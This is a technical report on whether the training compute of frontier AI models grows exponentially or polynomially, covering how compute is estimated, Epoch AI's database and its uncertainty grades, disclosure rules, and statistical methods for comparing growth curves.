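# Is the training compute of frontier AI models growing exponentially or polynomially? Testing growth shape with few and revised figures

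## What does it mean for training compute to grow exponentially or polynomially?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an AI model. Most are multiplications and additions of numbers with decimal places, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, is a language model, a system that learns from text and produces text. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, estimates that training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

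This rise is usually described as exponential, meaning that compute grows by the same factor every year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of headline figures updated on 5 November 2026, puts the factor at 5 for frontier language models since 2020. But growth can be very fast without being exponential. In polynomial growth, a quantity follows a fixed power of the elapsed time, such as its cube, so the yearly factor falls as the years pass. Over a short period, this can look much like exponential growth.

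### Operations, logarithms and rates

A FLOP is a unit of computational work, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its own methods, calculates the training compute of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020 that took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. The chip's top speed is 125 trillion FLOP/s, the guide assumes that training reached 30% of it, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Multiplying these four numbers gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The guide counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP, and it includes the training of any earlier model used as a component of the new one. Some charts use petaFLOP, each equal to 10¹⁵ FLOP, including Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025).

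Numbers this large are easier to handle as logarithms. The base-ten logarithm of a number is the exponent that 10 needs to equal that number, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. The logarithm of GPT-3's compute is about 23.5 and that of Grok 4's is about 26.7, a gap of 3.2, which corresponds to a ratio of roughly 1,700. A gap of 1 is an order of magnitude (OOM), or a factor of ten. Half an OOM is a factor of about 3, and 1.5 OOMs is a factor of about 31.

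Researchers report growth in training compute as a factor per year, as orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, or as a doubling time. For example, growth by a factor of 5 a year is equivalent to 0.7 OOM a year, since the base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.70, and to a doubling time of 12 months × log 2 / log 5, or 5.2 months.

A fourth quantity, the relative growth rate, is the main one used to compare growth shapes. It is the speed of growth at a given moment divided by the size already reached, or (dC/dt)/C, where C is compute and t is time in years. For fivefold yearly growth, it equals the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61 per year. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the relative growth rate gives the yearly factor.

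### Four shapes

Exponential growth has the formula C(t) = C₀e^(rt), where C₀ is the compute at time zero. Dividing its derivative, rC₀e^(rt), by C gives the relative growth rate, r, which is constant. The doubling time is therefore constant too.

Polynomial growth has the formula C(t) = a(t − t₀)^m, where m is the degree, t₀ is the origin (the date at which the curve starts from zero), and a sets the scale. Dividing the derivative, am(t − t₀)^(m−1), by C gives the relative growth rate, m/(t − t₀). This rate halves every time the age of the process, t − t₀, doubles. *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase* (Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell, 2015) derives the same result for epidemics, and also derives that the doubling time lengthens in proportion to the time since the start.

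Hyperbolic growth eventually outpaces exponential growth. Its formula is C(t) = a(t_c − t)^(−k), with k positive, and its relative growth rate, k/(t_c − t), rises without limit as the date t_c approaches. The formula gives an infinite value at t_c, which no physical quantity can reach. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, interpret the infinity as a sign that the process must change its character near that date.

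A kinked exponential is two exponentials joined at a break date t_b: C(t) = C_b e^(r₁(t − t_b)) before the break and C_b e^(r₂(t − t_b)) after it, where C_b is the compute at the break and r₁ and r₂ are the relative growth rates before and after it. Epoch AI drew such a curve through the ten largest language models at each date, with a break around mid-2020 and growth of 5.0x a year from then to May 2024.

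Three of these shapes belong to one family. Viboud and her colleagues start from the equation dC/dt = rC^p, which gives exponential growth when p = 1. When p is between 0 and 1, growth is slower and follows a polynomial of degree m = 1/(1 − p), so p = 2/3 gives a cubic. Hüsler and Sornette use the same equation with p above 1, which gives hyperbolic growth. The distinction between exponential and polynomial growth in AI compute is therefore less sharp than it sounds. A cubic is very different from an exponential, but a polynomial of degree 20 has p = 0.95, close to the exponential value of 1. Over any fixed period, a polynomial can match an exponential as closely as desired if its degree is high enough and its origin is far enough in the past.

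### How the shapes look on paper

On linear axes, all four curves rise and are hard to tell apart by eye. Taking logarithms turns some of them into straight lines. A semi-log plot shows the logarithm of compute against time, while a log-log plot takes the logarithm of both.

| Shape | Relative growth rate | Semi-log plot | Log-log plot, time counted from t₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | r | Straight line | Bends upward |
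| Polynomial | m/(t − t₀) | Flattens as time passes | Straight line with slope m |
| Hyperbolic | k/(t_c − t) | Steepens as time passes | Bends upward, more sharply |
| Kinked exponential | r₁, then r₂ | Two straight pieces | Two upward-bending pieces with a corner |

The second and fourth rows are easy to confuse. If growth slows at the break, a kinked exponential bends below a straight line on a semi-log plot, much as a polynomial does. Their forecasts differ because the yearly growth factor is constant again after a kink but keeps falling under a polynomial.

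It is just as possible to confuse an exponential with a hyperbola. Hüsler and Sornette fitted both to atmospheric carbon dioxide and found that they fitted about equally well within 1850–1954, and again within 1959–2009. Yet the exponential's growth rate more than doubled between the two periods, from 0.0066 to 0.016 per year. (The earlier figures come from ice cores and the later ones from air samples, so the two rates are not perfectly comparable.) A stretch of data can be too short to reveal that the growth rate is changing over the longer run.

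### The problem in six numbers

Suppose compute starts at 1 unit and we record it once a year. One column below follows a cubic with its origin a year before the first record, and the other multiplies by 5 each year.

| Year | Cubic | Fivefold exponential | Larger divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 27 | 25 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 64 | 125 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 125 | 625 | 5.0 |
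| 6 | 216 | 3,125 | 14 |

The columns are hard to tell apart in the first three years, and the cubic is ahead in the second. By the sixth they differ by a factor of 14. The cubic's yearly growth factors fall from 8 to 3.4, 2.4, 2.0 and 1.7, while the exponential's stays at 5, but an observer can use this difference to tell them apart only if the figures are known precisely. Epoch AI's most trusted grade of compute estimate, "Confident", has a margin of about threefold either way, which is larger than any gap in the first four rows. How much many more models would help depends on how widely they scatter around the curve.

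According to *The Western Africa Ebola virus disease epidemic* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2014), reported AIDS cases in the United States grew as a cubic function of time during the 1980s, although most modellers had at first expected exponential growth.

On a log-log plot, a polynomial should come out straight and an exponential should not, but the shape also depends on the date from which time is measured. A calendar date has no logarithm, so the plot has to use the time elapsed since some starting date. Measured from its true origin, the cubic above is a straight line of slope 3. Measured from one year earlier, the same six numbers form a curve, with a slope of 5.1 between the first two points and 3.5 between the last two.

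The choice of origin can also make an exponential look like a polynomial, and this distortion is the more awkward one for AI. On a log-log plot, an exponential has a slope of r(t − t₀) at time t. For fivefold annual growth with the origin t₀ in 2010, the slope rises from 16 in 2020 to 26 in 2026, which is a visible bend. With the origin in 1950, the year of the earliest entries in Epoch AI's database, the slope rises only from 113 to 122 over the same period. The curve is then nearly straight, and a reader could mistake it for a polynomial of very high degree.

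Bitcoin's price shows how much the choice of starting date can matter. On log-log axes, with time counted from the currency's first block in January 2009, sixteen years of daily prices lie close to a straight line with a slope of 5.64. When Baquero and Menezes (2026), in *Bitcoin's Power Law*, moved the starting date across a range they considered reasonable, the fitted exponent changed by nearly a factor of three. Training compute has no comparably clear starting date. Candidates include 1950, 2010 (where many of Epoch AI's trend lines begin), and June 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

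An analyst can choose a degree instead of an origin. If compute grows as the cube of the time since t₀, its cube root plotted against the calendar date is a straight line that reaches zero at t₀. Chowell and his colleagues applied the square-root version to Ebola case counts. Either way, the analyst must choose an origin or a degree that the plot alone does not settle, whereas the semi-log test for an exponential needs neither.

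### The headline rate, and what depends on its shape

This report tests Epoch AI's claim that the training compute of frontier models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. "Frontier" here means the five largest language models at any given date. Epoch AI adds that the trend among them has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, which is consistent with 5x a year, since 4 orders of magnitude at 0.7 a year takes 5.7 years. But this total is no evidence that the yearly growth factor was constant. Growth that began at 8x a year and slowed to under 4x by the end could produce the same total.

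The difference between exponential and polynomial growth may not matter much for describing the past, but it matters a good deal for extrapolating. Epoch AI, for example, recommended 4–5x a year as the baseline for expected future growth, before allowing for bottlenecks or speed-ups. The table below compares an exponential with two invented polynomials, none of them fitted to data. All three grow at about 5x a year in 2023, the middle of the period. The yearly factors show how much compute would multiply over twelve months if the relative growth rate at a given moment stayed constant.

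| Curve | Yearly factor in 2020 | In 2023 | In 2026 | Total growth from 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 625x |
| Polynomial, degree 21, origin 2010 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 108x |
| Polynomial, degree 8, origin 2018 | 55 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 26x |

The last curve is probably too extreme to take seriously, given what it implies for 2020. The middle curve is harder to dismiss at a glance, yet after only four years it is a factor of six below the exponential. That puts it outside Epoch AI's interval, since constant growth over the same four years would give a 256-fold rise at 4x a year and about a 1,300-fold rise at 6x. An interval for the rate of an exponential does not include the additional uncertainty about whether growth is exponential.

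The same choice arises in projecting how many notable AI models (ones that are highly cited, widely used, state of the art or historically important) developers will publish each year. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), extending exponential growth of 18% a year gave 162 models in 2030. A straight line adding three or four models a year gave 68 and fitted the record for 2010–2024 slightly better. Epoch AI nevertheless used the exponential for its median scenario and the line for its conservative one. Such projections can help regulators estimate how many models will exceed a compute threshold, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP that the European Union's AI Act uses to identify models that pose "systemic risks".

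Forecasts of the 2014 Ebola epidemic that assumed exponential growth greatly overestimated its final size. Chowell and his colleagues found that national totals looked roughly exponential, while the district outbreaks that made up those totals grew closer to linearly or quadratically. The totals kept rising quickly in part because the disease kept reaching new districts. The wrong growth shape was probably not the only reason for the overestimates, since control measures and changes in behaviour also slowed the spread, but the researchers advised trusting an exponential forecast for only one or two months ahead.

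## Where do training-compute figures come from?

Developers rarely publish training-compute figures, so most points on published charts are estimates by outsiders, based on whatever information they could find. A single estimate can be off by as much as a year or two of growth. The size of the error depends mainly on which facts about the model are public, because those determine which method an estimator can use.

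### Statements, operation counts and hardware

The simplest source is the developer. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI put the training compute at 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days. A petaFLOP/s-day is the work a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does in a day, or 86,400 seconds, so the total is 3,640 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI copies reported figures like this into its database, but they may be calculated rather than measured. OpenAI got this one by counting operations, as an outsider would.

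Counting requires two facts: how many parameters the model has (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and how much data it processed. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Passing one token forward through the network takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as much. The total is therefore:

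training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which gives a training compute of 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. If a developer trains on the same data several times, the token count includes each pass.

The formula is a shortcut, and it can overestimate compute if it counts every parameter. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, for example, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so only those should count. For the original 2017 Transformer, Epoch AI calculated the compute layer by layer and got 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The shortcut gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, using the model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in lookup tables, which involve almost no arithmetic. Without them, the shortcut gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸. An error of about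 40% is small compared with fivefold yearly growth, so the shortcut gives a useful estimate when the parameter count and the amount of training data are known.

Without those facts, an estimator can fall back on the hardware method used for ImageGPT in the previous section. Large training runs typically reach 30–50% of the chips' peak speed, a share called utilisation. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an Nvidia estimate that training GPT-3 would take 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips about a month. An A100's peak speed is 312 trillion FLOP/s, so 1,024 of them running at full speed for 30 days would perform 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP. At 30–50% utilisation, the total is between 2.5 and 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is consistent with the operation count.

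Epoch AI prefers counting to the hardware method because estimators often have to guess the utilisation. In Epoch AI's analysis of 63 frontier models released since 2018, only 22 had a utilisation estimate. Estimators often have to guess the number format too. Chips run faster when they store each number in fewer bits, and if a developer does not report the format, Epoch AI assumes 16-bit wherever the chip benefits from it. The format can matter more than utilisation. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model on one V100 chip for a week but did not give the format, which alone leaves a fourfold uncertainty in the compute estimate.

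### GPT-4 and inference from spending

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its parameter count, training data or hardware. The company claimed to have spent $100 million on the model, and Lohn used that figure to estimate its training compute. Eight A100 chips rented for $32.77 an hour at full price, or $11.57 under a three-year contract, so $100 million would buy between 24.4 and 69.1 million chip-hours. Lohn assumed that each chip averaged 163 trillion FLOP/s, which gives a total of between 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

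Epoch AI's estimate is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it derived from secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

| Estimate for GPT-4 | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Lohn, full rental price | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Lohn, three-year contract price | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Full rental price, but with chips at 30% of peak speed | 0.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, central estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, 90% interval implied by its confidence grade | 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ |

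Varying the rental price alone changes Lohn's estimate by a factor of 2.8. He also assumes a speed of 52% of the A100's peak, which is slightly above the usual range. At 30%, the low end falls to 0.8 × 10²⁵, and the highest estimate is about five times the lowest. This range is still based on the assumption that the $100 million is exact and all paid for the final training run. If half of it went on preparatory experiments, every figure derived from it would halve.

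Epoch AI's central estimate is within about a factor of two of both of Lohn's figures, which is about five months of growth at 5x a year. Yet Epoch AI gives its GPT-4 estimate its lowest grade, "Speculative", which means a margin of 31-fold either way. Taken literally, that margin means GPT-4 could have used only twice as much compute as GPT-3, or more than Grok 4, the largest run known. This range seems too wide for GPT-4, given what the spending suggests. The grade also has to cover entries with much weaker evidence. Still, the agreement between Epoch AI's and Lohn's estimates is only modest reassurance, because both depend on loose or secondhand information about the same run.

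### Inference from benchmark scores

If even the spending is unknown, an estimator can use the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Epoch AI takes models whose compute it knows and fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, with the score rising as compute rises. It can then find another model's score on the curve and read off the compute that would normally produce it. Combining many benchmarks makes the estimate steadier, and Epoch AI adjusts it if there is other evidence about the developer's computing resources.

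Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark's curve reaches 50% at 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 4.5. A score of 80% then corresponds to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a score of 82% to about 20% more. A score of 95% corresponds to 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a score of 97% to more than twice as much. The method is therefore least reliable for models that score close to 100%, which often include the largest ones.

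Estimating compute from benchmark scores can also bias the measured growth rate. Developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute, so comparing a new model with older ones overestimates its compute. If this happened year after year, the measured trend would be too steep. Epoch AI tries to avoid this by comparing models of similar efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, it used only reference models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, or more so.

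### What the figure includes

Two people who agree on every fact about a model can still give different figures for its training compute because they count different things. Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, is always counted. Epoch AI's earlier rules, in its *Epoch Database Guide*, defined training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task or dataset. Epoch AI now records fine-tuning in a separate column. It counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, so an 8-bit operation adds as much to the total as a more demanding 32-bit one.

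The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. A model produces many attempts at a task, and training strengthens the behaviour behind the successful ones. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes another 6, so the usual formula leaves out the compute used to produce the attempts, including any that are discarded. The hardware method is also harder to apply, because chips run less efficiently when they generate text. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI newsletter, assume 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. For a given number of chip-hours, the midpoints of those ranges give compute estimates that differ by a factor of more than two.

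Developers publish very little that could settle this. Malik (2026), in *CPSC 573 Final Project*, a student report from the University of Calgary, counted the entries in Epoch AI's files and found a figure for post-training compute (everything after pretraining) for only one of 3,237 models. This gap mattered little when post-training was a small addition to pretraining. If post-training takes a growing share, the gap makes the shape of the curve much harder to judge, because total compute could keep growing at the old rate while the recorded part slowed down.

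Training-compute figures don't consistently include the compute used to generate synthetic data (machine-made training data). AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind, spent most of its compute on simulated games that served as its training data, and Epoch AI counts that compute. For language models, Denain and Wu put synthetic data generation under research and development (R&D), outside the final run. One reason for the difference is that AlphaGo Zero's games were part of the training process itself, but a developer can move the same kind of work into or out of that process.

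The figure also excludes failed runs, trial runs and unreleased models, which together can cost far more than the run that produced the released model. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with each company's total spending on R&D compute. The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, came from the companies' filings for their January 2026 listings on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

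| Company | R&D compute spending | Period | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | Late 2024 to autumn 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% |

The shares are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run total comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. These are also shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a higher share of FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Still, all three companies used most of their R&D compute for work other than final runs.

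For anyone inferring compute from spending, separating final training runs from other R&D is a larger problem than the rental price. Treating a whole R&D budget as the cost of final runs would overstate that cost about fourfold for MiniMax and tenfold for OpenAI. News reports often do not specify which spending a figure covers. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, and Epoch AI takes this to cover all R&D compute. The trends in this report concern individual models, so they would not show growth in the compute used for experiments, however fast it was.

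### Epoch AI's database

Nearly all published work on compute growth uses one database, which Epoch AI first built for the 2022 paper *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. That paper had compute estimates for 98 notable models released since 2010. By May 2024, Epoch AI had 333 such estimates. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports over 450 as of April 2025, though this may include models from before 2010.

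The full database is much larger, because it also includes models that are not notable. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the guide to what the database covers, gives a total of 3,545 models on 13 June 2026, and a later count by Epoch AI is above 3,700. Many have no compute figure. In March 2026, Malik found one for 1,379 of 3,237 models, or 43%, which leaves 1,858 that cannot appear on a chart of compute at all. (How these gaps affect the measured trend is the subject of a later section.)

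A model is notable if it meets any one of several criteria, which Epoch AI currently sets as follows:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher;
- more than a million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark;
- historical significance;
- comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

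The cost threshold changes with the highest known training cost. The highest that Malik found in the files was $388 million, which put the threshold at about $3.9 million. The citation threshold has also changed from the 1,000 given in Epoch AI's guide of early 2024, although Epoch AI's FAQ still listed 1,000 in 2026. Such changes can alter a trend without any change in the models, as a later section discusses.

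Epoch AI's staff find models through research papers, news coverage and a weekly automated search. They aim to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and thin for the period before 2010, which has only 215 entries. If a developer releases several versions of a model, they prefer the one that used the most compute.

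Each entry has a confidence grade. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the grades have been defined by a 90% interval since June 2024. Before that, they described in words how many assumptions had gone into an estimate. The third column below converts each grade's margin into months of growth at 5x a year.

| Grade | Margin either way | Equivalent growth | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x | 8 months | Reported figures, or estimates that need only minor assumptions |
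| Likely | 10x | 17 months | An important detail is ambiguous |
| Speculative | 31x | 26 months | Plausible ranges, leaks or benchmark scores |

The grade applies to whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is least certain. It can therefore overstate the uncertainty in compute, as when a model with a reliable compute figure gets a poor grade because its parameter count is a guess. Independent errors would largely cancel out over hundreds of models, but an error shared by many estimates, such as a wrong assumption about utilisation, would not. If the shared error grew over time, it would change the slope of the trend.

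### What developers and regulators disclose

The evidence is getting worse for the largest models, which matter most for the frontier trend. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the developers of several of the most resource-intensive recent models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times. Outsiders can't count a model's operations without its parameter count and dataset size, and to use the hardware method they need a guessed or leaked training time. The report still describes training compute as something outsiders can estimate independently, but for these models they increasingly rely on spending, benchmark scores and secondhand reports.

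*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 14 AI companies on what they disclose. Only IBM and Writer, a company that makes AI for businesses, disclosed the compute of their final training run, and only they gave a total that included R&D. Neither is among the developers that set the frontier trend. DeepSeek came third on compute, with 44% of the available points, for disclosing details such as its type of hardware and the length of its final run. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model and that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 late.

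European regulators are entitled to more information about training compute than the public gets. Under Article 53 and Annex XI of the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must document the computing resources used in training, for example in FLOP, and the training time, and must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk. A developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or when it becomes clear that it will. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed over 30 models above that level in June 2025, two months before these rules took effect.

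The Act does not require developers to publish these compute figures. They must publish a summary of the content they used for training, and the Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk. A model's presence on that list would usually suggest that it had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but would not show whether it had used 2 × 10²⁵ or 5 × 10²⁶. The figures that regulators hold may also differ from Epoch AI's, because the Act's recitals include synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total.

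## How is a curve fitted to logged compute, and how are rival curves compared?

Nearly every published growth rate for training compute comes from a log-linear fit, a straight line through the logarithms of compute plotted against release date. The analyst chooses the line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. The table shows the arithmetic for four language models, using Epoch AI's compute estimates. The two "minus average" columns show how far each model is from the average of the four.

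| Model | Years after January 2020 | Log of compute | Years minus average | Log minus average | Product | Squared years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.4 | 23.5 | −2.85 | −1.8 | 5.13 | 8.12 |
| GPT-4 | 3.2 | 25.3 | −0.05 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | 3.9 | 25.7 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4 | 5.5 | 26.7 | 2.25 | 1.4 | 3.15 | 5.06 |

The products add up to 8.54 and the squared years to 13.6. Dividing the first sum by the second gives the slope of the best-fit line, 0.628 OOM a year, which is a growth factor of 10^0.628, or 4.2x a year. Four hand-picked models can't establish a trend, but Epoch AI applied the same calculation to 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024 and got 4.1x a year.

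### What taking logarithms assumes

The fit describes each model's compute as log C = α + βt + e, where α sets the level, β is the slope and e is the model's error, its distance from the line. Without the logarithm, this is C = 10^(α + βt) × 10^e, so errors multiply compute rather than add to it. A model with three times the compute on the trend line is therefore as far off as a model with a third of it. This suits compute estimates, whose margins of uncertainty are also factors. The fit also assumes that these factors are about as large for huge models as for small ones, which is more doubtful because the developers of the largest models disclose the least.

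Least squares can also fit an exponential to raw FLOP, and some charting software does so by default. The fit then depends almost entirely on the largest models. Missing Grok 4's compute by half adds nearly 3 million times as much squared error as missing GPT-3's by half, because Grok 4's compute is 1,700 times larger and the errors are squared. On the four models above, both methods happen to give 4.2x a year. If Grok 4's true compute were half the current estimate, the logged fit would drop to 3.8x and the raw fit to 2.8x. If GPT-3's were half its current estimate, the logged fit would rise to 4.9x and the raw fit would barely change.

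Epoch AI's fit to notable models has a mean squared error of 3.27. If the unit is squared orders of magnitude (OOM), models typically lie 1.8 OOM from the line, a factor of 64. If Epoch AI used natural logarithms, the factor is only 6. The published 90% interval for the growth rate, 3.67x to 4.62x a year, suggests that the unit is squared OOM. The interval implies a standard error of 0.030 OOM a year for the slope, which should equal the scatter divided by the product of √n and the standard deviation of the release dates. With 333 models and a scatter of 1.8 OOM, that standard deviation would have to be 3.3 years, which is plausible for models that span 14 years and cluster towards the end. With the smaller scatter implied by natural logarithms, it would have to be 1.4 years.

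Scatter is smaller among frontier models, at 0.86 orders of magnitude (OOM), or a factor of about 7. Much of that could be estimation error, because an estimate graded "Speculative", with a 31-fold margin, has a standard error of about 0.9 OOM.

If errors are symmetric on the log scale, half the models at any date lie above the trend line and half below, so raising 10 to the height of the line gives the median model's compute. The mean is higher, because a model at ten times the median raises the average far more than a model at a tenth of the median lowers it. For normally distributed errors with variance σ² in natural logarithms, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median. That ratio is about 7 for the frontier models and about 5,800 for the notable ones, where a few very large models dominate the average. The mean and median grow at the same rate only if the scatter stays constant. *How predictable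 is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) forecasts median costs because forecasting the mean would also require an estimate of the variance.

### Fitting the rivals

For a polynomial, the logged formula is log C = log a + m log(t − t₀). If the origin t₀ is fixed, this is a straight line on a log-log plot, and least squares can fit it. The analyst repeats the fit for many origins, all earlier than the first model, and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. If log C against time is straight or bends slightly upwards, the best origin is the earliest one the analyst allows, because a polynomial with a high degree and an early origin is nearly an exponential. If the origin is just before the first model, log(t − t₀) is much lower for that model than for the others, so that model alone can determine the degree.

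Adding a squared-time term avoids the search and gives the curve log C = α + βt + γt², where γ is the curvature. A polynomial's curvature at time t is −m/(2 ln 10 × (t − t₀)²), so the example from the first section with degree 21 and an origin in 2010 has a curvature of −0.027 in 2023. Its annual growth rate was then falling by about 0.054 OOM each year. The squared-time curve is useful for detecting a bend, but it forecasts badly. One that matched this polynomial's level, slope and curvature in 2023 would peak in 2036 and then predict shrinking training runs.

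A kinked exponential has the formula log C = α + βt + δ × max(0, t − t_b), where δ is the change in slope at the break date t_b. If the break date is fixed, ordinary regression can fit the curve. To find the break date in a comparison of Chinese and other language models, Epoch AI tried every month that left at least ten models on each side and kept the best-scoring one. It also tried curves with a jump at the break, but rejected downward jumps as implausible at the frontier. Epoch AI concedes that the minimum of ten models is somewhat arbitrary. Lowering it to five would have changed the preferred curve for non-Chinese models from a straight line with growth of 4.8x a year to a line that breaks in late 2019, with growth of 4.4x a year afterward.

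The hyperbola becomes log C = log a − k log(t_c − t), and the analyst searches for a date t_c later than the last model. As t_c gets later, this curve also approaches an exponential.

### Scoring the fits

Extra parameters let a curve follow the data more closely even if they describe nothing real. DeDeo (2012), in *Collective Phenomena and Non-Finite State Computation in a Human Social System*, faced a similar problem with Wikipedia's editing records. He studied runs of edits between one revert (an edit that undoes earlier changes) and the next. In one model, the chance of a revert fell as a power of the run's length, while the rival model was a sum of exponentials. For the most-edited article, four exponentials with eight parameters could reproduce the curve of the three-parameter power model, so closeness of fit could not decide between them. A comparison that penalised extra parameters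 strongly favoured the power model, but it used 45,220 edits, far more data points than the compute record contains.

The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) is a simple way to apply such a penalty:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of AI models, and L is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the curve. A lower BIC is better. *Bayesian model selection for linear regression* (de Benito and Wacker, 2015) sets out the Bayesian rationale for the penalty. A Bayesian comparison averages the probability of the data over all the parameter values that were possible beforehand, rather than using only the best ones. A flexible curve has many possible values that fit badly, which lower its average. If two curves were equally credible at the start, a BIC difference of 2 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favor of the curve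 with the lower BIC, and a difference of 10 means about 150 to 1.

With normally distributed errors, the formula becomes n(ln(2πσ²) + 1) + k ln n, where σ² is the mean squared error. For Epoch AI's 333 notable models, σ² is 3.27, and a straight line has two parameters (k = 2). That gives 333 × 4.023 + 2 × 5.81, or about 1,351, close to the published score of 1,351.86. The two should not match exactly, because the 3.27 comes from cross-validation (explained below), which gives a slightly larger error than the fit itself.

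With little data, this kind of penalty can favour a simple curve that is wrong. De Benito and Wacker simulated a coin that landed heads 55% of the time. The comparison at first favoured a fair coin, and support for the bias built up only after about 600 tosses. With a small dataset, the penalty could likewise favour an exponential even if growth were polynomial.

The BIC scores of two curves are comparable only if both curves were fitted to the same numbers. A likelihood is a probability per unit of whatever the curve predicts, so it changes when compute is logged. To convert the score of a logged fit to the raw scale, the analyst has to add 2 ln(C ln 10) for every AI model in the data, where C is that model's training compute. For GPT-3 alone, this adds 110 points. Without the correction, the logged fit would appear better by thousands of points whatever the true growth shape. Switching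 from base-10 to natural logarithms would also raise the score of 1,351.86 by 555 points, although the differences between logged curves would stay the same. It is safest to fit every rival curve to logged compute in the same base.

### F tests, held-out data and resampling

An F test can compare two curves if one is a special case of the other, as a straight line is of the squared-time curve with γ = 0. Let S₀ be the sum of squared errors for the simpler curve and S₁ the sum for the fuller one, which has k parameters in all, q of them extra. Then:

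F = ((S₀ − S₁)/q) / (S₁/(n − k))

A large F means that the extra parameters removed more error than chance usually would. With 333 models, one extra parameter must cut squared error by about 1.2% to pass the test at the 5% level, and by 1.7% to be preferred under BIC.

Neither threshold is right for a kink, because an analyst who tries 100 break dates has 100 chances to find one that fits well by chance. Epoch AI uses a chi-squared test, which works much like an F test in large samples. Its p-values agree with its BIC scores only if it counted three extra parameters for a kink, rather than the usual two (the change in slope and the break date). The heavier penalty is defensible given the search over break dates, but for notable models it widens the exponential's lead over the kink from 0.4 BIC points to 6.2.

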